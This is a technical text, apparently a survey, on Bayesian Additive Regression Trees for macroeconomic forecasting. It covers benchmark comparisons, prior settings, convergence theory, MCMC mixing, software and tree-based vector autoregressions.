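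Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the fitted tree structures contribute. McCartan and Huang took trees from the first and last iterations of the fitting algorithm and estimated new leaf values for both sets. With few trees, those from the last iteration predicted clearly better. The gap narrowed with more trees, and it was fairly small at 500 trees on their first data set, which concerns the age of sea snails. They conclude that adding many small step functions matters most and that learning the structure of each tree matters little.

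Linero, Murray and Bose (2026), in *Bayesian Additive Distribution Regression*, advise against very large numbers of trees because the model then cannot learn from the data which points to treat as similar. They cite the decline in accuracy that Chipman and colleagues observed. Results on individual data sets also support their advice. McCartan and Huang drew 200 trees at random from the prior, added linear terms and estimated only the coefficients. The results came close to full BART on average, but on a small data set about servomechanisms the random trees explained about 20 percentage points less of the variance than full BART did.

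### Setting the priors from the data

In principle, a prior should not depend on the data, but the default BART priors do. The leaf prior depends on the lowest and highest outcomes, the noise prior on a regression fitted to the sample, and the possible thresholds on the observed predictors. The likelihood then uses the same data again. The usual objection is that this can make the posterior too confident and too dependent on chance features of the sample.

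Chipman and colleagues concede that the method sacrifices Bayesian coherence, but argue that researchers rarely have reliable prior knowledge about an unknown function of many predictors, and that it matters more to avoid a prior "in severe conflict with the data". They found that the exact settings made little difference as long as the prior covered the plausible values without being far too wide. In a simulated example with 100 observations and 100 trees, the out-of-sample predictions from a default-like setting and a very conservative one had a correlation of 0.995.

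This is a good answer for data without extreme values. It is weaker for economic series in which one quarter can quadruple the range and make the prior far too wide for the rest of the sample. Economists also have more prior knowledge than the argument assumes. A forecaster can use decades of growth data from many countries to set a reasonable range for quarterly growth in advance.

In forecast tests, calculating the range from the full sample leaks information about later outcomes into earlier forecasts. Calculating it separately for each forecast date avoids the leak, but the prior then changes abruptly when an extreme quarter enters the sample. Part of the change in the forecasts after such a quarter will come from the new prior rather than from what the model has learned about the economy.

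### The 2010 tests

Chipman and colleagues tested BART on 42 real data sets with between 96 and 6,806 observations. They split each data set at random 20 times, trained the methods on five sixths of the observations and predicted the rest. They compared BART with gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. They used cross-validation to choose the settings for each of these other methods. They tested two versions of BART, one with its default priors and one with settings chosen by cross-validation from 24 combinations.

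A method's score on each of the 840 splits is its root mean squared error divided by the lowest error that any method achieved on that split, so the best possible score is 1.

| Method | Median | 75th percentile | Splits above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, tuned | 1.037 | 1.117 | 9.0% |
| Random forests | 1.053 | 1.181 | 16.2% |
| BART, default | 1.055 | 1.164 | 11.8% |
| Neural networks | 1.055 | 1.195 | 9.0% |
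| Gradient boosting | 1.068 | 1.189 | 13.6% |
| Lasso | 1.196 | 1.762 | 29.5% |

Tuned BART was the most accurate, but its median error was only about 1.5 percent lower than that of random forests. Default BART matched random forests and neural networks at the median and did somewhat better at the 75th percentile. It needed no tuning, while tuned BART needed 121 model fits for each training set. The 840 splits come from only 42 data sets, so the small differences at the median are less certain than the number of splits suggests. The lasso's much larger errors show that many of these data sets contain strong nonlinear effects, which may not be true of GDP growth or inflation.

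Random forests outperformed BART in a separate test of identifying chemically active compounds from 266 molecular characteristics. They ranked a randomly chosen active compound above a randomly chosen inactive one 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for tuned BART and 72.5 percent for default BART.

The other main test used a function that the statistician Jerome Friedman had introduced in 1991:

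$$f(x) = 5x_5 + 10x_4 + 20\left(x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2)$$

The predictors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Chipman and colleagues generated data sets of 100 observations and added irrelevant predictors to bring the total number of predictors to 10, 100 or 1,000. The table gives the median root mean squared error over 100 simulated data sets, measured against the known true function.

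| Method | 10 predictors | 100 predictors | 1,000 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, tuned | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| BART, default | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Random forests | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| Neural networks | 1.01 | 1.71 | not available |

When only five of the 1,000 predictors were relevant, tuned BART hardly lost accuracy, but default BART lost accuracy and fell well behind boosting. Chipman and colleagues attribute this to the default noise prior and the default of 200 trees. With 100 or more predictors, they had to base the noise prior on the standard deviation of the outcome, which in one example was 4.87 although the true noise level was 1. Using 200 trees may also have made it harder for the algorithm to find the relevant predictors. Cross-validation chose 50 trees and the aggressive noise prior in 60 percent of these cases.

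A forecaster with 115 lags and fewer than 200 quarters has about as many predictors per observation as the middle column, so the defaults are worth checking. But the remedy may differ, because growth is much harder to predict than the outcome in the Friedman data, where noise accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance. With growth, an aggressive noise prior could cause overfitting.

Chipman and colleagues also ran a simulation closer to that situation, in which they set the function to zero so that the outcome was pure noise. With 10 or 100 predictors, all of BART's 90 percent intervals for the function contained zero or came close to it. With 1,000 predictors, some intervals at the training points were far from zero, but intervals at new points were very wide and tended to contain zero. Noise therefore does not easily produce false signals in BART, at least when the observations are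 independent.

### Benchmarks from 2026

McCartan and Huang compared default BART with random forests and gradient boosting on 16 data sets, again with 20 random splits each. BART, here with 75 trees, had the highest average accuracy, even when boosting was tuned by cross-validation. But 12 of the 16 data sets match ones from the 2010 comparison in name and size, so the study tests BART against newer software on mostly familiar data.

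McCartan and Huang originally had 17 additional data sets but dropped two because they were panels, which follow the same units over time. On one of these, about strikes, BART's out-of-sample $R^2$ was −0.208, so it predicted worse than a constant equal to the mean. They explain that panel data need additional structure, such as a separate intercept for each unit. Economic data are often panels, and a researcher who uses BART on them without this structure may get poor predictions despite the good benchmark results.

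BART did less well against newer models called tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables of data. To predict a new outcome, the network reads the new table's training rows and needs no further fitting. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested BART against them on 81 regression data sets, each limited to 10,000 observations, half of which were used for training. BART used its default priors.

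| Method | Median $R^2$ | Median CRPS, as a share of the outcome's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular foundation models (range) | 0.864–0.899 | 0.134–0.152 |
| BART, default | 0.846 | 0.195 |
| Neural network, tuned | 0.846 | 0.168 |
| Neural network, default | 0.820 | 0.213 |
| Gradient boosting, tuned | 0.736 | 0.244 |
| Gradient boosting, default | 0.570 | 0.363 |

All nine foundation models had a better average rank than BART for point predictions, as did all seven that produce predictive distributions on the CRPS. The best one's median CRPS was 31 percent lower than BART's. BART's 90 percent intervals contained more than 90 percent of outcomes but were substantially wider than those of the foundation models. Intervals that are too wide are safer than ones that are too narrow, but they make the forecasts less informative.

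Gradient boosting's low scores are weak evidence of how BART compares with it, because Zhao and colleagues trained the boosting model to predict 199 quantiles and calculated its point prediction from them. A user who only wants point predictions would normally train the model for those. The other results show that default BART is no longer among the most accurate general-purpose methods for tabular data, though it remains competitive with other tree methods. Both benchmarks split observations at random, so neither tests whether a model can forecast the future from the past. They also do not test how well it performs with fewer than 200 observations of strongly correlated series.

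### What the theory guarantees

Statisticians have also studied whether BART finds the true function as the sample grows. The posterior concentrates at rate $\varepsilon_n$ around the true function $f_0$ if

$$\Pi\left(\lVert f - f_0\rVert_n > M_n\varepsilon_n \mid \text{data}\right) \to 0$$

for any sequence $M_n$ that goes to infinity. Here $\Pi$ is posterior probability, and the distance is the root mean squared difference between the two functions at the observed values of the predictors. A faster rate means that the posterior closes in on the truth with less data.

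Ročková and van der Pas (2017), in *Posterior Concentration for Bayesian Regression Trees and Forests*, proved the first such results for Bayesian regression trees and their sums. They assume a limit on how abruptly the true function can change:

$$|f_0(x) - f_0(y)| \le C\,\lVert x-y\rVert^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the slope of the function is bounded. If only $q$ of the predictors matter, the posterior concentrates at the rate

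$$\varepsilon_n = n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+q)}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Apart from this factor, no method can do better for all functions of this kind. The model does not need to know $\alpha$ or which predictors matter, and there may be more predictors than observations. The proof requires independent normal noise with known variance and treats the predictors as fixed numbers.

The rate is slow when many predictors matter. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the error takes 8 times as much data for one relevant predictor, 128 times for five and 4,096 times for ten. Like other sums of trees, BART does better when the true function is additive. According to Linero and colleagues, if the truth is a sum of functions with at most $d$ predictors each, the rate depends only on $d$ and the smoothness $\alpha$. For a sum of two-way interactions with $\alpha = 1$, halving the error takes about 16 times as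 much data.

### Why the proof needed a different depth prior

The prior in this first proof draws the number of leaves, then gives all trees of that size the same probability. BART's software instead uses a prior that splits one node at a time. Ročková and Saha (2018) studied this kind of prior in *On Theory for BART*. Their proof requires the probability of trees with more than $k$ leaves to fall at least as fast as $e^{-Ck\log k}$ for some positive constant $C$, so that very large trees are extremely unlikely.

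They could not establish this for the original prior. Its splitting probability falls slowly with depth, while the number of possible nodes doubles at every level. At depth 10 a full tree has 1,024 nodes, each of which splits with probability 0.0079, so about eight would split. Ročková and Saha therefore replace the splitting probability with

$$p_d = a^{d}, \qquad a < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $a = 0.45$, the expected number of splits among the same 1,024 nodes is 0.35. Under this prior, and with a fixed number of trees, they proved that the posterior concentrates at the rate $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+p)}\sqrt{\log n}$, where $p$ is the total number of predictors. The posterior also puts little probability on trees much larger than necessary, which helps explain BART's resistance to overfitting.

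Ročková and Saha's proof technique fails for the original prior, but they did not show that this prior leads to a slower rate. The choice seems to matter little in practice, as Wenkel and colleagues found very similar results with both priors. The modified prior can produce larger trees on average. Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use it with $a = 0.45$ in *BFTS*, a method for choosing between treatments in health apps. At this value, a node is more likely to split than under the original prior down to depth 4 and less likely from depth 5, and the mean number of leaves is 3.3 instead of 2.5. The modified prior does rule out huge trees, but these rarely occur in a sum of 200 trees anyway.

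### Smooth splits

The limit $\alpha \le 1$ arises because each tree is a step function. A function with a gently changing slope is easier to estimate in principle, but step functions cannot exploit this. Linero and Yang addressed this with soft trees, in which an observation's weight shifts gradually from one branch to the other as the predictor crosses the threshold.

In the tree for GDP growth with leaves at 0.7 and −0.8, the prediction fell by 1.5 points when production growth moved from −0.9 to −1.1 percent. If a soft split instead gives the upper leaf a weight of 55 percent at −0.9 and 45 percent at −1.1, the prediction falls only from about 0.03 to −0.13. Soft splits require more computation, because each observation affects every leaf of a tree and the algorithm must estimate the leaf values together.

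According to a summary by Linero and colleagues, soft trees extend the near-optimal rate for additive functions to any $\alpha > 0$. For a sum of one-predictor functions with $\alpha = 2$, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with 8 times at the limit for ordinary trees. Ročková and Saha point out that Linero and Yang proved their theorem for a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below one, giving the data less weight than in the standard posterior.

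### From the theorems to 200 quarters

These theorems describe what happens as the number of independent observations goes to infinity. A typical macroeconomic sample has about 200 quarters, and each depends on the ones before. The proofs also assume that the predictors are fixed numbers, but in a VAR this quarter's shock becomes part of next quarter's predictors. Ročková and van der Pas's theorems therefore do not cover time series, though an extension is conceivable because they build on a general theory by Ghosal and van der Vaart that also covers observations that are not independent and identically distributed.

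Dependence also reduces the information in the sample. An interest rate can stay above a threshold for a decade, so a split at that threshold may have 100 quarters on each side but compare only two or three separate episodes that also differed in many other ways. The theorems also assume one true function for the whole sample, but the relation between interest rates and growth may have changed over 50 years.

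A sample of 200 observations is small even when the data are independent. Ročková and Saha allow the number of predictors to grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, which rises from 2.3 to 3.8 as the sample grows from 200 to two million. If we still put 115 predictors into their convergence rate, doubling the sample reduces the main term by only 0.6 percent.

McCartan and Huang derived a rate that depends less on the number of predictors, for ridge regression on random trees from the prior:

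$$n^{-1/3}(\log n)^{(p-1)/3}$$

It requires a different kind of smoothness, which limits how sharply the predictors can interact. But with ten predictors, this expression increases with the sample size until about 8,100 observations, then falls. At 200 quarters, it provides no useful bound on the error.

Ročková and van der Pas, like Ročková and Saha, measure error in their theorems as an average over the predictor values in the sample. A posterior can therefore concentrate at the optimal rate and still be badly wrong in the first quarter of a crisis, when the predictors take values not seen in any earlier quarter. Concentration also does not guarantee that 90 percent intervals contain 90 percent of outcomes.

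## How the model is fitted and turned into a forecast distribution

A model with 200 trees has too many combinations of questions, thresholds and leaf values for researchers to calculate its posterior exactly, so they draw samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes a long sequence of small random changes to the model. Chipman and colleagues use a form of MCMC called backfitting, which updates one tree at a time to fit what the other trees leave unexplained.

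### One sweep through the trees

The algorithm starts with trees that have no splits. In the walk-through by Tan and Roy, each tree starts with an equal share of the average outcome. With four trees and average growth of 0.6 percent, every tree would start at 0.15. A sweep then takes each tree in turn through four steps:

1. Subtract the predictions of all the other trees from the outcome. If growth was 1.2 percent in some quarter and the other trees add up to 0.9, the residual for that quarter is 0.3.
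2. Propose one random change to the tree. With probability 0.25 the proposal is to grow the tree by splitting a leaf, and with probability 0.25 to prune it by merging two sibling leaves. With probability 0.40 it is to change the question at a node, and with probability 0.10 to swap the questions of a node and its child.
3. Accept or reject the proposal, using the residuals from step 1. After a rejection, the tree keeps its old structure.
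4. Draw new values for all the leaves of the tree, even if its structure has not changed.

After the last tree, the algorithm draws the noise variance. With $e_i$ for what all the trees together leave unexplained in quarter $i$, and $\nu$ and $\lambda$ from the noise prior, the draw is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\nu\lambda + \sum_i e_i^2}{\chi^2_{\nu+n}}$$

With 200 quarters of data and $\nu = 3$, the draws of the noise variance lie near the average squared residual, with a standard deviation of about 10 percent of that average. The sweep is then complete, and the current trees and noise variance form one draw from the chain.

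Petrillo (2024), in *Very Fast Bayesian Additive Regression Trees on GPU*, puts the typical acceptance rate at 10 to 30 percent. At that rate, 20 to 60 trees in a 200-tree model would change structure in a sweep.

### Why the leaf values drop out

Growing a tree adds an unknown, because two leaf values replace one. Comparing models with different numbers of unknowns usually requires reversible-jump MCMC, which has special rules for creating and deleting parameters. Chipman and colleagues avoid this by averaging the likelihood over all possible leaf values, weighted by their prior. The resulting marginal likelihood is a single number for each tree structure, so the algorithm can compare a tree with two leaves directly to one with three. It draws the leaf values only after choosing the structure.

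The average has an exact formula because both the noise and the prior on the leaf values are normal. He, Yalov and Hahn (2018), in *XBART*, write it in terms of the number of residuals $n_b$ in each leaf and their sum $s_b$. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and leaf variance $\tau$, the log marginal likelihood is a constant plus

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_b\left[\log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau n_b}+\frac{\tau s_b^2}{\sigma^2(\sigma^2+\tau n_b)}\right]$$

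The first term is negative and penalizes each leaf. The second is large when the residuals in a leaf mostly have the same sign.

### A worked split

Take a leaf with ten residuals, a noise variance of 1 and a leaf variance of 0.25. A proposed split separates five residuals that sum to −4 from five that sum to 5. Before the split, the leaf has $n_b = 10$ and $s_b = 1$, and its contribution to the formula is

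$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\tfrac{1}{3.5}+\tfrac{0.25\times 1}{3.5}\right]=-0.59$$

After the split, the two new leaves contribute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\tfrac{1}{2.25}+\tfrac{0.25\times 16}{2.25}\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\tfrac{1}{2.25}+\tfrac{0.25\times 25}{2.25}\right]=0.48+0.98=1.47$$

The difference is 2.06, so the split multiplies the marginal likelihood by $e^{2.06} \approx 7.8$.

The decision also depends on the prior and on how easily the algorithm can propose the move and its reverse. If $R$ stands for the residuals, $T$ for the current tree, $T^*$ for the proposed one and $q$ for the probability of proposing a move, the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

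$$\frac{p(R\mid T^*)}{p(R\mid T)}\times\frac{p(T^*)}{p(T)}\times\frac{q(T^*\to T)}{q(T\to T^*)}$$

Suppose first that the leaf is the entire tree. The default depth prior gives a tree with two leaves a probability of 0.55 and a tree with one leaf 0.05, a ratio of 11. The prior also includes the probability of choosing this predictor and threshold, but that probability also appears in the proposal and cancels. If growing and pruning are equally likely proposals, the product is $7.8 \times 11 \approx 86$, and the algorithm is certain to accept the split.

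If the leaf is instead one of two in a tree that already has a split, the prior ratio falls to $0.2375 \times 0.894^2 / 0.7625 = 0.25$. The proposal ratio is 2, because there are two leaves to grow but only one pair to prune in the reverse move. The table also includes a split that explains nothing, with sums of 0.5 on both sides.

| Leaf and split | Likelihood ratio | Prior and proposal ratios | Chance of accepting the split | Chance of accepting its removal |
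|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tree, sums −4 and 5 | 7.8 | 11 | 100% | 1.2% |
| One of two leaves, sums −4 and 5 | 7.8 | 0.50 | 100% | 26% |
| One of two leaves, sums 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 41% | 100% |

The algorithm often accepts useless splits, but it also removes them easily.

Once the sampler has accepted the informative split, it draws the two leaf values from normal distributions with means $-4/9 \approx -0.44$ and $5/9 \approx 0.56$ and a standard deviation of one third. The residuals in the two leaves average −0.8 and 1, so the prior has pulled both means almost halfway to zero.

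The leaf standard deviation of 0.5 in this example is larger than the default in a big model. With 200 trees and growth that has ranged over 10 points, the default would be 0.18, and the same split would multiply the marginal likelihood by only 1.7. Each split therefore matters less when the trees are weak, and is easier to reverse.

### From draws to a forecast

Each retained draw $k$ consists of a noise variance $\sigma_k^2$ and a function $f_k$, which is the sum of the draw's trees. To forecast from today's predictors $x$, the forecaster calculates $f_k(x)$ for every draw. The average of these values is the usual point forecast, and their 5th and 95th percentiles give a 90 percent interval for expected growth. To get an interval for growth itself, the forecaster adds a random shock with variance $\sigma_k^2$ to each $f_k(x)$ before taking the percentiles.

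The two intervals can differ greatly. If the values of $f_k(x)$ are roughly normal with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval for expected growth runs from −0.1 to 0.9 percent. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the interval for actual growth runs from −1.3 to 2.1 percent.

Chipman and colleagues checked the first kind of interval on data sets simulated from the Friedman function, each with 100 observations and ten predictors. Over more than 200 repetitions, their 90 percent intervals contained the true function 87 percent of the time at the training points and 93 percent at new points. They warn that coverage may be lower at extreme predictor values, where the prior pulls the estimate toward the center.

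With $K$ draws, the predictive distribution is an average of normal densities:

$$p(y\mid x,\text{data})\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}N\left(y;\ f_k(x),\ \sigma_k^2\right)$$

The forecast distribution can be asymmetric even though it is an average of symmetric components. For example, 80 percent of the draws might place the latest quarter in normal times and predict growth of 0.6 percent, while the other 20 percent place it beyond a threshold and predict −1.9 percent. The point forecast is then 0.1 percent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the distribution has two peaks, and growth near the point forecast is less likely than growth near 0.6. If the standard deviation is 1, the peaks merge into one with a long left tail, and the 5th percentile is 2.7 points below the mean while the 95th is only 2.0 points above it.

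A model with 200 weak trees is unlikely to produce a gap of 2.5 points in a one-quarter forecast, because many trees would have to change their predictions in the same direction. Asymmetry is more likely when the forecaster simulates several quarters ahead and the simulated shocks push only some paths across thresholds.

The number of draws matters most for the tails. Only about 50 of 1,000 simulated outcomes lie below the 5th percentile, and because successive draws resemble each other, those 50 contain less information than 50 independent draws would. Calculating the percentile from the average of the draws' normal densities removes the randomness of the simulated shocks, but the estimate still depends on how well the draws represent the posterior.

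### Evidence that the chain mixes well

A chain mixes well if it moves freely among the plausible sets of trees. Chipman and colleagues found that backfitting "mixes dramatically better" than sampling for a single tree, which tends to stay near one large tree. In their Friedman example with 100 observations, fitted values from two runs with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.9994. In their drug-discovery data, four runs of 250,000 iterations gave essentially the same results. They therefore recommended one long chain over several short ones.

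This is good evidence that the point forecasts are stable but weaker evidence about the intervals, because two chains can have nearly identical averages and both understate the uncertainty. Petrillo thinks the chain's tree structures do not converge in most problems, although the predictions may still be good enough because the algorithm redraws every leaf value in each sweep. He cites an example by Pratola in which the structures were stuck and 90 percent intervals for the function contained it only 54 percent of the time.

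### Why a chain can get stuck

Ronen, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixing Time Lower Bound for a Simplified Version of BART*, proved that mixing can be extremely slow for a single tree. They measure it by the number of iterations after which the chain's distribution is close to the posterior, starting from the worst possible tree. In their model the predictors take finitely many values, the outcome is bounded, the variances are fixed, and the algorithm can only grow and prune. With $f_0$ for the true function and $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance, the mixing time is, with high probability, at least

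$$\exp\left(\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_0(x))}{\sigma^2}-O\left(\sqrt{n\log n}\right)\right)$$

The first split is the obstacle because the algorithm can replace it only by pruning the tree back to its root, which means removing splits that explain the data well. In the worked example, it accepted the removal of a root split 1.2 percent of the time. With 100 residuals instead of ten and the same averages on each side, the likelihood ratio rises from 7.8 to about $7 \times 10^{15}$, so the algorithm would almost never remove the split.

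In a sum of trees, another tree can take over the effect of a root split, which then explains little and is easy to prune. Ronen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the root split obstructs full BART as much as it does a single tree.

Some of the same researchers later conceded that the 2022 bound could mislead practitioners. Different tree structures can represent the same function, so failing to visit all of them may be harmless, and the software never starts from the worst possible tree. In *On the Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, Tan, Ronen and colleagues (2024) therefore studied the hitting time, which is the number of iterations the algorithm needs, starting from trees without splits, to reach a set of structures that can represent the true function with few or no unnecessary parameters.

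They proved that, in large samples, the expected hitting time grows at least in proportion to the square root of the sample size if the true function is a sum of effects of independent predictors and the model has no more trees than there are effects. The same lower bound holds with any number of trees if two predictors matter only in combination and the algorithm cannot use change moves. For a single tree, the hitting time can still grow exponentially. These results assume independent observations, discrete predictors and a fixed noise variance, and apply to a slightly modified algorithm that picks the next tree at random.

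### Mixing with 200 quarters

Neither theorem shows that BART mixes badly in a macroeconomic sample. If the predictable part of growth has a quarter of the variance of the noise, the main term in the exponent of the 2022 bound is 25 for a sample of 200 quarters. But the correction is about 33 times an unspecified constant, so the bound may not rule out even immediate convergence. The $\sqrt{n}$ result also does not cover the default model in a typical large VAR. Each equation of the VAR used by Clark and colleagues has 115 lags, which allow at most 115 separate additive effects, fewer than the default 200 trees. The result could be relevant to a model with 50 trees if at least 50 lags mattered.

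Experiments with the full algorithm are more informative. Both teams ran eight chains with 200 trees on samples of different sizes, starting at 200 observations. They used the Gelman–Rubin statistic to compare the chains. It is close to 1 when the chains differ from each other no more than each varies across its own iterations, and values above 1.1 conventionally indicate poor mixing. Ronen and colleagues found that the statistic rose with the sample size and exceeded 1.1 on all four of their full data sets, which had between 6,435 and 116,640 observations, even though they discarded the first 5,000 iterations. Tan and colleagues found the same upward trend on six data sets, though its strength varied widely.

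Forecasts can be reliable even when this value is high. On a data set about breast tumors, the statistic was 1.74, but the chains' prediction errors differed by at most 0.1 percent. Each chain varied so little over time that even this tiny difference produced a high value.

Samples of 200 observations caused the least trouble in these tests, which is reassuring for macroeconomists, but the data sets had at most 36 predictors and no time dependence. In a VAR, many lags and interest rates are close substitutes, so one chain may split mostly on one rate and another chain on a different one. Their forecasts will agree while the two rates move together but may diverge when the rates do, for example in a financial crisis. Chains should also get stuck more easily when the series is highly predictable, such as the level of an interest rate, than when it is growth, because removing a good split lowers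 the likelihood more when the noise is small.

### More chains, more trees and different moves

Running several chains is the simplest precaution. A forecaster can compare the chains' forecasts, including the tail percentiles, and pool the draws if they disagree modestly. Pooling widens intervals that were too narrow because each chain explored only part of the posterior. The result is still approximate because pooling gives every chain equal weight, even one that found a much less probable set of trees. Petrillo suggests running at least two chains of 2,000 iterations and discarding the first 1,000 of each. Popular packages discard 100 to 500 by default. Ronen and colleagues advise using more chains as the sample grows.

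Tan and colleagues found that discarding more iterations or starting the chains from trees fitted by boosting sometimes increased the disagreement between chains. They suspect that the chains settled around different peaks of the posterior.

In their experiments with 10 to 500 trees, adding trees consistently improved mixing but had varied effects on accuracy and interval coverage. They also proved that, when the true function is additive, the mixing time stops growing with the sample size if the model has enough trees. The proof guarantees this with twice as many trees as there are possible single trees. Four yes-or-no predictors already allow 238,145 different trees, so the theorem would require 476,290. The result explains why extra trees help but gives no usable guidance on how many to choose.

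Another option is to raise the temperature $T$, which means using the likelihood ratio to the power $1/T$ when deciding whether to accept a move. At $T = 3$, the ratio of 7.8 in the worked example becomes 2.0, and the chance of accepting the removal of the root split rises from 1.2 to 4.6 percent. In tests by Tan and colleagues, higher temperatures improved both mixing and interval coverage, but the ordinary temperature of $T = 1$ often gave the smallest prediction errors. A chain that stays at a high temperature doesn't sample from the posterior, so Tan and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature gradually from 3 to 1. This schedule gave the best mixing.

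Changing the moves has had less practical success so far. Tan and colleagues proved that combining enough small moves into one proposal also stops the mixing time from growing with the sample size, but this requires a large number of moves. In their simulations, limiting the usual set of moves made little difference to full BART. For single trees, Ronen and colleagues found that change and swap moves did not remove the bottleneck. On the full data sets, the predictor at the root changed in fewer than 0.2 percent of iterations.

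### Software

Economists often need BART as one part of a larger model, such as one with stochastic volatility, so the software must let them alternate tree updates with their own sampling steps. The R package dbarts has a limited interface for this. The newer stochtree, described in *StochTree* (Herren, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), offers one in both R and Python, and also supports linear equations in the leaves and a noise variance that depends on the predictors. The R package BART covers the widest range of outcome types, according to the comparison in *ShrinkageTrees* (2026), but many of its extensions are for survival data, which forecasters rarely need.

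XBART saves time by discarding a tree in each sweep and growing a new one from the root, instead of making small random moves. At each node it evaluates all candidate splits with the marginal likelihood formula above and chooses one at random, with probability proportional to likelihood times prior. He and colleagues recommend running only 40 sweeps and discarding the first 15, whereas standard BART needs thousands. Because XBART has no accept-or-reject step, its draws do not come from the BART posterior, and He and colleagues caution that the draws probably understate the uncertainty.

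A compromise is to start standard MCMC from XBART's trees. According to *Stochastic Tree Ensembles for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2022), He and Hahn obtained better interval coverage by starting several chains this way. XBART grows its trees randomly, so different chains can start from different plausible fits, which may explain the apparent conflict with the results for chains started from boosted trees. By default, stochtree runs 10 XBART-style sweeps followed by 100 MCMC iterations. That may be enough for a point forecast, but only about five of 100 draws lie below the 5th percentile, so a forecaster interested in the tails should run many more iterations.

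### Running time

Chipman and colleagues found that the time for a few iterations grew in proportion to the number of observations, while the time for a full run grew with the square of that number, because larger samples led to larger trees. Splitting a single chain among processors helps only a little, since updating each tree requires the residuals from the one before. *bartMachine* (2013) reports a gain of about 30 percent from using four processor cores instead of one. Separate chains and separate forecast dates can be run in parallel.

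Petrillo's Python package, bartz, runs BART on graphics processors (GPUs). With ten million observations or more, it was about 100 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor and an estimated 500 times faster than dbarts. The table compares full GPU runs of bartz with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, each with its default number of trees.

| Data set | Observations | Predictors | BART, seconds | XGBoost, seconds | BART error | XGBoost error |
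|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.1 million | 11 | 19 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Road traffic | 2.0 million | 14 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.258 |
| Simulated | 4.0 million | 1,000 | 43 | 11.1 | 0.790 | 0.707 |

BART remained much slower and was no more accurate on these data. Its trees were almost completely stuck, since hardly any of them returned to a single leaf during a run. With 2,000 trees, the errors fell to 0.131, 0.227 and 0.601, but the runs took more than five times as long.

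These gains are of little use with 200 quarters of data, because a GPU sweep takes roughly the same time for any sample up to about a million observations, and on an ordinary processor dbarts is two to three times faster than bartz for small samples. Computation in macroeconomics is heavy mainly because the model is refitted many times. A test with 23 equations and quarterly forecasts from 1997 to 2020 requires about 2,200 separate fits. With 2,000 sweeps of 200 trees per fit, one chain per equation takes nearly 900 million tree updates, and each additional chain per equation adds the same number.

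## Vector autoregressions built from trees

The simplest way to build a VAR from trees is to give each series its own sum of trees. Huber and Rossini do this in BAVART. For $M$ series with $P$ lags each, their model is

$$y_t = F(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad F(x_t) = \left(f_1(x_t), \dots, f_M(x_t)\right)'$$

The vector $x_t$ contains all $MP$ lagged values, and each $f_j$ is a sum of 250 trees that can split on any of them. Each equation has its own trees, so a system with 23 series would have 5,750. Fewer may be enough, since Clark and colleagues cite earlier tests on macroeconomic data in which the log score improved up to about 50 trees per equation and then hardly changed.

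### Separating the correlated shocks

Shocks that hit different series in the same quarter are correlated, so the equations are not independent regressions. Huber and Rossini put the series in a fixed order and let each equation include the shocks of the equations before it. With growth $g$ first and an interest rate $r$ second, this gives

$$g_t = f_1(x_t) + u_{1t}$$

$$r_t = f_2(x_t) + a\,u_{1t} + u_{2t}$$

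where $u_{1t}$ and $u_{2t}$ are independent. Suppose that $a = 0.3$ and that the two shocks have standard deviations of 1 and 0.4. The total shock to the interest rate then has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6 with the growth shock. If growth comes in two points above its prediction, the model expects an interest rate 0.6 points higher than the lags alone imply.

This form lets the algorithm update one equation at a time. Given current values of $a$ and $u_{1t}$, it subtracts $a\,u_{1t}$ from the interest rate and updates the rate's trees by ordinary backfitting. It then draws $a$ as the coefficient of a linear regression and updates the stochastic volatility of the shock. A system of 23 series has 253 coefficients like $a$. Huber and Rossini give them a horseshoe prior, which pulls small coefficients strongly toward zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged.

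The order of the series can affect the results, because the priors and the changing variances apply to the ordered shocks. Clark and colleagues avoid the ordering in most of their models by assuming that a few common factors cause the correlation:

$$\varepsilon_t = \Lambda\delta_t + e_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ contains the factors, $\Lambda$ measures how strongly each series responds to them, and the remaining shocks $e_t$ are independent across series. With two factors and 23 series, $\Lambda$ has 46 entries. Once the algorithm has drawn the factors, it can again update the equations separately.

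### Forecasts beyond the next quarter

BAVART predicts only one period ahead. For longer horizons, Huber and Rossini simulate the path step by step:

1. Take one posterior draw of the trees, the shock coefficients and the volatilities.
2. Calculate $F$ from the latest data, simulate next period's variances, and add a random shock to obtain a simulated value for every series.
3. Put these values in the place of the most recent lags and repeat step 2 until the path reaches the desired horizon.
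4. Repeat the whole procedure for many posterior draws.

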